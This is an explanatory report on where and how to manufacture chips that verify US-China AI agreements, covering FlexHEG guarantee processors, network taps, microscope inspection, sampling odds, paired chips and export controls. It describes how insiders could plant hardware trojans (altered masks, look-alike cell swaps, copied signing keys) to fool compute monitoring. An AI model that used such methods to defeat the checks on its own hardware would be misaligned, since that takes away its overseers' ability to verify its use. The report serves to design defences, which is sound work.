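# Making AI treaty verification chips in a neutral country or an internationally owned factory

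## What is a treaty chip, and why does it matter who makes it?

A treaty chip is a small security chip that checks or reports how AI hardware is used, so that states can verify an agreement on AI. Researchers have proposed such chips mainly with the United States and China in mind. Each government would allow the chips into its own data centres and would have to trust the reports from chips in the other's. That trust depends partly on who made the chips, because a manufacturer can hide a change that later inspection may miss, and can also stop delivering chips. One proposed solution is to make them somewhere that neither government controls, either in a neutral country or in a factory owned by an international organization. No such factory exists, and few authors have written about where to build one.

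### Why rivals would want to check

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of AI chips, which run in data centres for months. These chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), also run the finished models. An agreement could, for example, cap the computation that goes into a single model or require certain tests before anyone releases one. Satellite images could not show whether a developer was following either rule.

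A state that limits its AI development while its rival does not ends up weaker, and the danger it was trying to avoid may arrive anyway. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, that states may refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check on each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, which the United States and China would lead. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

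In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declarations about its large-scale AI computing are true, and that the state is not doing more in secret, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A treaty chip helps inspectors check the declarations and look for secret computing in known data centres. It cannot help in data centres where it is not installed, which is one reason Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

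Ordinary inspection would settle many of the same questions, but an inspector who can read a company's code and models can also copy them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that so much openness could harm national security and even speed up the race by passing technology between competitors. Ideally, they write, a trusted third party would look at everything and report only whether each side had complied, but a body that all the major powers would trust is extremely difficult to find. They therefore propose using a device as the third party. But someone has to manufacture the device, and the distrust that ruled out a human inspector then applies to the manufacturer.

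### Where the talks stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI but had announced no limits that a treaty chip would check. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had made government talks on AI one of the main results of their May summit in Beijing. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington had issued no parallel statement.

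In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each side alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. Within a week, both governments had agreed to an incident channel and a regular dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

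The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed on one substantive point: no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how that would work in practice.

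In the same week, the United States placed new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the restrictions, along with Bessent's remark that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Under any plan for treaty chips, the two governments would depend on a shared supply of one kind of chip while in dispute over the supply of another.

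The subject has moved faster outside government. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* in the newsletter amodo. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries might check each other's commitments. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and they want further research and testing before anyone settles on a practical arrangement.

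### Two places for a treaty chip

The most fully developed design puts the treaty chip beside the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues, who described the design for ARIA, a British research funding agency, call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It consists of a guarantee processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can inspect all data and instructions going in or out. It can also read some of the AI chip's internal state. The enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory.

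The guarantee processor turns what it observes into signed statements. It signs each one with a private key, which is a secret number it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that processor and that nobody altered it. Processors in thousands of devices can pool their records to support a single statement, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* operations", without revealing the true figure or anything about how the model works. Other statements could be about a chip's rough location or a model's score on a safety test. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the private key and can also blow tiny fuses that leave the AI chip useless.

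States could use the device only for reporting, or they could also give it rules to enforce, such as a ban on training models above a certain size without particular safety features. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might have to install a software update about every three months, and would block the AI chip if none arrived. A treaty chip that can block AI chips as well as report on them gives its maker more ways to misuse it.

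The other place is on the network link between AI chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A device called a network tap can copy this traffic, and analysts can then compare the copy with what the owner declared. Baker and colleagues propose doing this analysis on small, separate computer clusters that both sides can physically guard, so that the raw traffic stays confidential. For the copy to count as evidence, the tap would have to sign it too, or at least a short digital fingerprint of it. Otherwise the owner of the data centre could substitute a falsified record.

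A tap can monitor less than a guarantee processor because it misses activity inside an AI chip that never crosses the link. Its advantage is that engineers could fit some versions to existing AI chips. The two designs are not sharply distinct (Baker and colleagues classify FlexHEGs as network taps), and neither is ready for use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. The RAND authors think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

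### How a chip is made, and where a maker could alter it

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Many companies that sell chips own no fab. Nvidia, for example, designs its processors but has them made by TSMC in Taiwan, which is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Fabs differ by process node, the generation of technology they run. Nodes are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer nodes, which are harder to make chips on. AI chips need the newest nodes, but security chips can often be made on a mature node, here meaning 28 nanometres or larger, and many more countries have fabs that run mature nodes.

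A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip, made in its design or in the fab. It might leak a key when it receives a certain sequence of data, or switch the chip off. Someone could insert one at any stage of production.

Making a chip starts with its design. Engineers describe in code what the circuit should do, and software converts the code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a file with the exact shapes for each layer of the chip. The layout of a treaty chip could be public, and experts from both countries could inspect it, but they might still miss a weakness that looks like an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the FlexHEG series, recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates random numbers, and anyone who can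 predict a generator's output can guess the keys made from it.

The foundry then prepares the layout for printing. It adjusts the shapes to compensate for the way light blurs fine detail, and fills empty areas so that the surface polishes evenly. Masks are made from this modified layout. Each mask is a patterned plate that the fab uses to print one layer, and a chip on a mature node needs a few dozen. The masks never match the designers' file exactly because of the foundry's changes, so an insider who added a few extra gates in an empty area could pass them off as part of those changes.

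The fab then builds the chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for hundreds or thousands of small chips. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a mask, and either etches away the exposed pattern or implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. It then cleans the wafer and starts the next layer. The whole run commonly takes two to three months. Someone inside the fab could swap a single mask for an altered one. A subtler attack would change only the atoms implanted in a few transistors, so that one of them always gives the same output while the wiring still looks perfect in a photograph.

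Next, needles touch each chip on the wafer to test it, and a saw cuts out the ones that work. Test circuits give deep access to a chip's inner state, so an attacker can use them later if a tester leaves them switched on. This stage may matter more than any other for a treaty chip, because it is a natural time to give each chip its private key. If the factory writes the key in, a dishonest employee can copy it and later sign false statements without needing a trojan in the chip. Letting each chip generate its own key avoids this theft, provided its random numbers are unpredictable.

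The last step is packaging, in which a plant mounts the bare chip on a base, connects it and seals it. A different company in a different country often does this work. A worker there could swap in another chip or hide a second one under the same cover, and so could anyone who intercepted the shipment on its way to the customer.

### What a state fears from a fab it does not control

The obvious worry is that a rival could tamper with the chips on either side. A trojan could make the rival's own chips falsely report compliance, or interfere with work in the other side's data centres. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism, which one bloc might use to restrict the other's AI chips in unexpected ways. An attacker would have to compromise a great many chips to train a large forbidden model, but perhaps only one to smuggle a powerful model out of the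 protected system.

Cutting off the supply of treaty chips requires no secrecy. If an agreement requires a treaty chip in every new AI server, whoever can stop deliveries can stop the other side's data centres from growing. Chinese officials would recognise this risk immediately, having watched Washington tighten and loosen export controls on AI chips for years. A stockpile would reduce the harm from a cut-off, but it would also give the state being monitored a large number of spare treaty chips.

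Any fab is in some country's territory, so it could be seized. The host government could take it over, perhaps under pressure from one of the two powers, or an army could capture it in a war. The new occupant would get the masks, the finished stock and the test equipment, and could keep making chips that looked genuine. Chips delivered before the seizure would still work, but nobody could trust later deliveries, and both sides would begin to doubt chips from the months just before it.

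Secrets could leak in two ways. A guarantee processor has access to everything that enters or leaves an AI chip, which may include the model itself, so a hidden channel in the processor would be very useful for spying. The factory's own secrets could also leak. Its machines and manufacturing recipes are the sort of technology that the United States tries to keep from China, and a plant that admits staff or observers from both countries gives each a chance to learn from it.

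### The arrangements on offer

Petrie and colleagues ask that the supply chain for guarantee processors be secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. Aarne and Petrie add measures for monitoring the fab, but they leave open which country it should be in and who should own it. Evidence on those questions has to come from export-control law, the conduct of neutral states, and the few laboratories and plants that rival governments have managed to share.

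Ordering the chips from a commercial foundry in a third country would be quickest. Such a foundry already has machines, trained staff and a record of delivering, but it also has shareholders and other customers, and it must obey the laws of its host country and perhaps those of the states whose technology it uses.

If an international organization owned the fab, both powers would have a formal say in how it runs. A host agreement, the treaty between such an organization and the state where it is located, could shield the plant from local courts and officials. The organization's members would have to pay for a whole factory whose main product is a small chip, and they would still have to buy its machines from outside suppliers.

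The rivals could instead do without a neutral maker by each producing their own version of the treaty chip and putting one of each in every device. Neither side could then cheat unless the other's chip failed to detect it. Neutral production is hardly worth setting up unless it offers something this arrangement does not.

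## What does a neutral factory add to inspection and to chips made by both sides?

One alternative to a neutral factory is to pair chips from both sides. The other is inspection, in which the two powers would buy treaty chips from any competent maker and take some apart to look for changes.

### Taking chips apart

A chip's transistors lie under layers of metal wiring, so nobody can check its logic from the outside. A laboratory can strip these layers off one at a time (delayering) or remove silicon from the back until the transistor layer shows. It then photographs the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope, which picks out details far too small for an ordinary microscope. Software joins thousands of these pictures and compares the result with the layout file.

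The comparison goes cell by cell. Standard cells are small ready-made blocks that each do one simple operation, and a foundry supplies designers with a library of perhaps a few hundred types. Swapping a handful of cells can be enough to insert a trojan.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method on four real chips made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, all mature nodes that a treaty chip could use. One researcher played the attacker and altered the design files, because nobody can rewire a finished chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Each file received ten changes at random places, which made the matching chip appear to contain four extra cells and six substitutes. The defenders had to find the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells without knowing what to look for or where.

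| Process node | Extra cells found | Substitutes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

They found 37 of the 40, and all three misses were substitutes on the 28 nm chip. Their software also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them because of dust or debris. That is a tiny share of 3.4 million cells, but somebody has to check each alarm. The test was easier for the defenders than a real attack would be, because a cell chosen at random often looks quite unlike the one it replaces, and a competent attacker would choose more carefully.

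### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same pictures to find out whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. They compared cells by their vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright spots, and averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove the noise. All four libraries contained cells that do different jobs but look identical or nearly identical. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical via patterns, which sharper pictures of the same kind would not tell apart.

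Their improved software found all 24 substitutes from the original test, including the three that the earlier team had missed. It raised 30 false alarms at 90 nm, 16 at 40 nm and 91 at 28 nm, but more than 5,000 at 65 nm because of bright flaws in the pictures. It cannot detect a substitute that looks identical to the original. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues worked out on paper how a few such swaps could disable a basic security check in an open-source processor without changing the wiring.

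Designers can leave the look-alike cells out of the chip, so that any swap an attacker makes would be visible. At 28 nm, this meant banning nine types of cell. The chip grew by 0.013%, and the speed and power penalties were below 0.05%. The designers of a treaty chip could adopt this rule from the start.

Ordinary imaging would still miss a change to the atoms implanted in a transistor. Microscopists can make such changes visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. Puschner and colleagues compare chip images with an original layout they assume is clean, so their method would miss a flaw already in that layout. Ideally, inspectors would compare the scanned chip with the human-readable code that describes its circuits, but Baker and colleagues list that as an open research problem.

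Designers can also try to make a layout harder to tamper with before it goes to the fab. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, hardened layouts while three specialists tried to insert trojans. Even the most optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest used a 7 nm process, much newer than a treaty chip needs, so its results may not apply to a simpler chip.

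### What a sample can catch

Imaging of this kind destroys the chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-rays can leave it intact but need a particle accelerator to show enough detail, and that infrared images are too coarse. Inspectors therefore have to examine a sample and make inferences about the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest randomly selecting about one in 1,000 finished devices.

If inspectors pick each chip with probability p and an attacker has altered n chips, the sample misses all the altered chips with probability (1 − p)^n and includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie give the second formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the chance of sampling none. They correctly calculate that with 1,000 altered chips, a sample of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one.

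Sampling an altered chip helps only if inspectors recognise the alteration. If imaging reveals it with probability d, the chance of catching at least one altered chip falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^n. The table uses d = 0.5 as an illustration, because the 2023 team found half of the substitutes at 28 nm. Aarne and Petrie suggest a saving, which is to fully image only some of the sampled chips, and the table's last column assumes that inspectors image one in ten.

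| Altered chips | Chance of sampling at least one (p = 1/1,000) | Chance of catching one if d = 0.5 | Chance of imaging at least one (p = 1/10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

The formula with d assumes that each examination has an independent chance of detecting an altered chip, which is reasonable when dust or noise causes the misses. It overstates the chance of detection when every altered chip has the same alteration and the examination can't distinguish it from the genuine design. In that case d is zero for all of them, so examining more chips doesn't help.

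How much protection sampling gives depends on how the attacker gets in. An altered mask prints the same change on wafer after wafer, so it could easily affect thousands of chips, and a sample would probably include one. Someone swapping chips at the packaging plant to steal a model might need to swap only one. Inspectors would have to test about 3% of all output to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of 100 altered chips. If only one chip were altered, they would have to test, and so destroy, 95% of all output to have the same chance.

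Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so an attacker inside the factory could not steer an altered chip to a chosen data centre. This helps against the one-chip attack, but not against someone who intercepts the delivery after the device has been assigned.

Even a modest chance of detection may deter an attacker who has to stay hidden. Such an attacker is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A government that would lose the whole agreement and face retaliation might not accept even a 10% chance of being caught.

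The laboratory work is manageable. Sampling one in 1,000 of a million treaty chips means imaging 1,000 chips. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours to image, and at that rate four microscopes running day and night would need about a year. That chip had only about one square millimetre of logic, and a larger one would take proportionally longer. False alarms could be the bigger nuisance. At 91 per chip, people would have to check about 91,000 suspicious cells.

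### One chip from each side

Pairing the chips avoids the need to find a trojan. In the version that Aarne and Petrie describe, everything passes through two guarantee processors built to the same specification, one designed and manufactured by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the FlexHEG series, point out that engineers already run processors in parallel to catch random faults in safety-critical equipment. The treaty version would use the same method to catch deliberate faults.

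Suppose the American chip contains a trojan that makes it understate how much computation a training run used. The Chinese chip gives the true figure, so the two disagree and the false report is not accepted. This works whether the trojan came from the design or the fab, and even if a microscope could not have shown it. Pairing also works when there is only one altered chip, which is where sampling is weakest. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

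Pairing a chip from each side does not protect against a mistake in the shared specification, since both chips would reproduce it. The two chips also have to agree on every output when nothing is wrong, which takes some engineering. For example, a chip that draws its own random numbers will not match its partner by default. Aarne and Petrie leave these details open.

A more serious weakness is that either bloc can now stop the device by supplying a chip that deliberately gives a wrong answer, which forces a mismatch and locks the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several makers may increase this risk. They suggest using three processors that vote, so that the other two would outvote a single rogue chip.

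| Arrangement | Makers an attacker must control to forge a report | Makers an attacker must control to stop the device |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 |
| Two chips that must match | 2 | 1 |
| Three chips, majority decides | 2 | 2 |

The third chip has to come from a maker that neither bloc controls, because a bloc that made it would have two votes and could forge any result. The scheme therefore still needs a neutral factory, but this factory would need less trust than one that made every chip, since it could do harm only by siding with one of the blocs.

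Using two or three chips also requires a comparator to check their reports against each other. An attacker who controls the comparator can ignore a disagreement and pass on the false report, and an attacker who can open the enclosure can reach the comparator. Both sides therefore have to trust the comparator and the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures that guard the other's AI chips, since it has a strong incentive to make them hard to break. They do not think this would work for the guarantee processor itself, because the licensing mechanism could be rigged.

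Aarne and Petrie estimate that redundancy might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. They do not think this rules it out, but it is still a lot to ask of companies. In *Part II* they guess that a tolerable burden would be 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with high-level political backing. At 10%, paired chips would therefore need governments that really wanted the agreement.

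### Trusting only chips made at home

Cankaya goes further and drops the idea of a mutually trusted chip. In this scheme, each government trusts only processors that it made and assembled itself, and distrusts all others even after inspection. Neither government would therefore trust a chip from a neutral factory.

The scheme uses network taps, with processors from separate supply chains each computing a fingerprint of the same traffic. The fingerprints go to the other government, while the data centre's owner keeps the underlying records. The other government can later demand that a random selection of these records be checked in a sealed computing environment that releases only an answer in an agreed form. Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10% as much as the existing hardware it is fitted to, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya also wants governments to be able to fit it within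 weeks or months, a timetable that a new factory could not match.

The drawback is that guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch the equipment for as long as it ran, whereas a FlexHEG enclosure is meant to protect itself. Cankaya published this early draft to invite corrections.

It raises a problem that applies equally to paired chips. When two results disagree, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether somebody cheated, the software has a bug or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Excusing every mismatch as a malfunction would make cheating safer, but the agreement would collapse if governments treated every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to escalate an investigation until it finds the cause.

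### Neutral inspectors

Neutrality may be more useful in that investigation than on the production line. If an American laboratory reported finding a trojan in a sampled chip, Chinese officials might suspect it of faking the pictures, and they could not check the chip themselves because taking the pictures would have destroyed it. A laboratory that both sides accepted in advance could examine other chips from the same batch.

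In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Treaty chips would presumably be among these. Because chip makers reveal little about their processes, they also propose neutral third-party verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. But a neutral authority can check chips from somebody else's factory, and the survey's conclusions do not depend on the factory being neutral.

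Some of the inspection skills already exist outside the two powers. *Backside Delayering of Integrated Circuits for Digital Forensic Analysis* (van der Biezen, Fukami and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in October, describes joint work by the Dutch and Swedish national forensic laboratories on stripping away a chip's layers from the back. Such laboratories would need more microscopes and staff to check treaty chips in bulk, but that is a far smaller undertaking than building a fab.

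### What is left for a neutral factory

Preventing tampering is not the best reason to build a neutral factory, because paired chips protect against it better. An attacker would have to corrupt two makers who are watching each other. The attack that Dorschel and colleagues studied needs only one person with access to the design files, and an intelligence service can recruit that person in a neutral country as well as anywhere else. It might even buy the company, as American and West German intelligence secretly did with Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments around the world.

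Still, a neutral site would make inspection more effective. Dorschel and colleagues limit their study to attackers who swap cells because they see no practical defence against a foundry that is free to change anything. A rival government might control a whole factory in its own territory, including the people who run the tests. In a neutral factory, that government would more likely have to work through a few insiders, and sampling and supervision there would have a much better chance of stopping them.

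A neutral factory has a clearer advantage on supply, because neither government could halt the other's deliveries just by closing its own factories. Inspection does not protect deliveries. Paired chips arguably make them less secure, because every new AI server in China would need an American-made chip and every new one in the United States would need a Chinese-made chip. The threat of retaliation might stop either government from cutting off the other over a minor dispute, but it would not restrain a government that had already decided to leave the agreement and wanted to delay its rival.

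A neutral factory would also keep the rival's hardware away from the AI models. In a paired device, one of the two processors with access to the model comes from the other bloc. The comparator checks only the outputs that reach it, so it might miss a secret signal in a chip's radio emissions or power use. Pairing protects manufacturing secrets better, because each bloc keeps its machines and recipes at home, while a neutral factory might have to admit observers from both.

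Neutral production is weakest against seizure. If each bloc makes its own chips, each factory sits on its bloc's home territory, and an army that captured one would control only one chip in each pair. A neutral factory concentrates the entire supply in a place that neither power defends as its own territory. Later sampling might reveal that an occupier had altered the chips, but it could not replace the lost production.

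The case for neutral production therefore rests mainly on supply and on keeping the rival's chips out of the data centre. The supply advantage disappears if one of the powers can stop the factory by withholding the machines, software or spare parts it needs.

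## How far do American and Chinese export controls reach into a third country's fab?

A fab in a neutral country may still need permission from Washington or Beijing. Both governments claim the right to regulate some goods that foreign companies make abroad, which lawyers call extraterritorial control. These controls could affect the fab when it ships its chips and when it buys the machines, software and materials to make them.

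Suppose a company in a third country makes treaty chips on a 40 nanometre process. Its machines come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the chip's designers used American software. The company sells the chips for $10 each to a data centre in China.

### Four ways American law can bind the fab

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls. They cover everything in the United States and every American-made item wherever it goes, so an American machine is still covered after a foreign fab buys it. They cover chips made abroad only in certain cases.

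The first is the de minimis rule, which looks at American content. A foreign product bound for China normally falls under American controls if more than 25% of its value comes from controlled American parts:

share = value of controlled American parts ÷ price of the finished product

The calculation includes only parts that would themselves need an American licence to go to China. If the $10 chip contained $1 of such parts, the share would be 10% and the rule would not apply. The machines don't count, because no part of them ends up in the chip. BIS has set the threshold at zero for a few products. It also has special rules for American encryption technology, which the designers of a security chip would have to check.

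The foreign direct product rule can apply to a foreign-made product if it was made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was made with such technology. Almost any fab outside China meets this condition, and most fabs inside China do too. BIS therefore adds a second condition about the product, its buyer or its use, which differs between versions of the rule.

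The version for advanced computing chips depends on performance, and a 40 nm security chip would not come near it. Two other versions could catch the treaty chip despite its old process node:

- A version from 2020 covers products for Huawei and some other listed companies, however simple the product. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. To use FlexHEG, it would have to build the treaty chip into its own hardware, and the fab would need an American licence to supply it.
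- A version from October 2022 covers parts for supercomputers in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single precision within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large hall. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) A few thousand Nvidia H200 chips packed closely together would exceed that. Many AI chips are much weaker at such precise arithmetic, so not every AI cluster would qualify.

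Large AI clusters are where governments would want treaty chips. If the fab knew its chips were going into a cluster that met the definition, it would probably need a licence under current rules.

The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive anything under American control, and BIS often refuses one. If the Chinese data centre's operator were on the list, it would need a licence to receive any treaty chips that the rules above put under American control. BIS could also list the fab itself, which would cut off its American machines, spare parts and software. That is probably the quickest legal way to stop the fab.

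A fab's ownership could also bring it under US controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to affiliates they own by half or more, a change that DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls the 50% rule. BIS then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the rule returned, it could apply to a jointly owned fab in which listed Chinese companies held half the shares.

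The last set of rules applies to people. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help make advanced chips at fabs in China, even if no American goods are involved. American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese fabs within days. The rule does not cover a mature-node fab in a third country. BIS could try to extend it, but American law only lets the agency restrict Americans' work connected with certain weapons or with foreign military, security or intelligence services, so it would need to argue that treaty chips fell into one of these categories.

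| American rule | Does it apply to the example today? | How BIS could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis | No, if controlled American parts are 25% of the value or less | Set a zero threshold for treaty chips |
| Foreign direct product | Yes if the chips are for Huawei or a large enough supercomputer; otherwise probably not | Add treaty chips, or more buyers, to the rule |
| Entity List | Only if the buyer is listed and the chips are under American control | List the fab |
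| Limits on US persons | No | Add work at the fab, if it can show a legal basis |

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule that took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced computing chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. None of the five countries is under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick included them because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere.

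A second part of the rule applies worldwide and requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on), which about 760 H200 chips would reach. There is no de minimis allowance, so a covered American chip stays controlled even inside a foreign product.

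The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures in response, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

The rule, including the part addressed to foundries, is aimed at advanced chips, and a mature-node treaty chip is not one. BIS presumes that certain logic chips are controlled AI chips unless someone shows otherwise, and the new rule makes this harder for designers in the five countries. As *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains, the presumption starts at the 16 and 14 nm processes, and one way to rebut it has been to show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A 40 nm treaty chip is well outside the presumption.

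American export controls could still affect a plant that joined treaty chips to AI chips. Sending the AI chips to Malaysia for that work, for example, would now require a licence unless an exemption applied. A fab in one of the five countries could therefore be free to make the treaty chip but still have difficulty delivering a finished FlexHEG device.

### Machines, spare parts and software

The fab depends on its suppliers long after it opens. The table gives rounded industry estimates of world sales around 2024. Chinese toolmakers have gained market share since then, mostly in China.

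| What the fab needs | Main suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints the pattern | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) | ASML 90% by value |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam 45%, Tokyo Electron 25% |
| Deposition, which adds thin layers | Applied Materials and Lam (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | Applied 80% of machines that deposit metal by sputtering |
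| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | KLA 55% |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US-based, German-owned) | 31%, 30% and 13% |

ASML's share is so high partly because only it makes the very expensive machines that the newest chips need. Nikon and Canon are more realistic alternatives for mature nodes. No American company sells lithography machines for mass production, but ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington jurisdiction over some of them. American companies are much harder to avoid in etching, deposition and inspection.

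After its suppliers leave, a fab can keep its machines running while it has spare filters, lamps, pumps and chamber linings. Engineers can also strip one machine to repair another. But without the suppliers' calibration and software support, more chips are faulty, and the fab's own staff can't fix some breakdowns. A new fab is much more vulnerable than an established one because it needs the suppliers' engineers to install the machines and get them working together.

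In October 2018, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed maker of memory chips, on the Entity List shortly before it was due to begin mass production. American engineers left within days, and mass production did not start as planned. In 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua of the trade secret theft at the centre of the dispute, but the factory had already lost more than five years.

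In late May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, without first publishing a rule, saying they now needed licences to supply chip design software to customers in China. Synopsys stopped sales and services there and took no new orders. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare earth exports, and the companies then began restoring access.

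The halt lasted less than six weeks. A treaty chip project could withstand one of that length once the design was finished, because its designers need the software mainly while drawing the layout or correcting a fault. But a foundry also needs such software to make its own changes to the layout, so a longer halt could prevent it from fixing a security flaw. It is more worrying that a few private letters were enough to stop the supply. The supply resumed because China had something to withhold in return, and a small neutral country would have less to bargain with.

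### The bill to widen American tool controls

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would make it harder to escape American controls by buying Dutch or Japanese machines. Members introduced it in both houses in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would ban exports to China of lithography machines one generation behind the newest and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law.

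The bill would give allied countries 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, BIS would have to claim jurisdiction over all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington lobbying group that supports the bill. The main targets are ASML, Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

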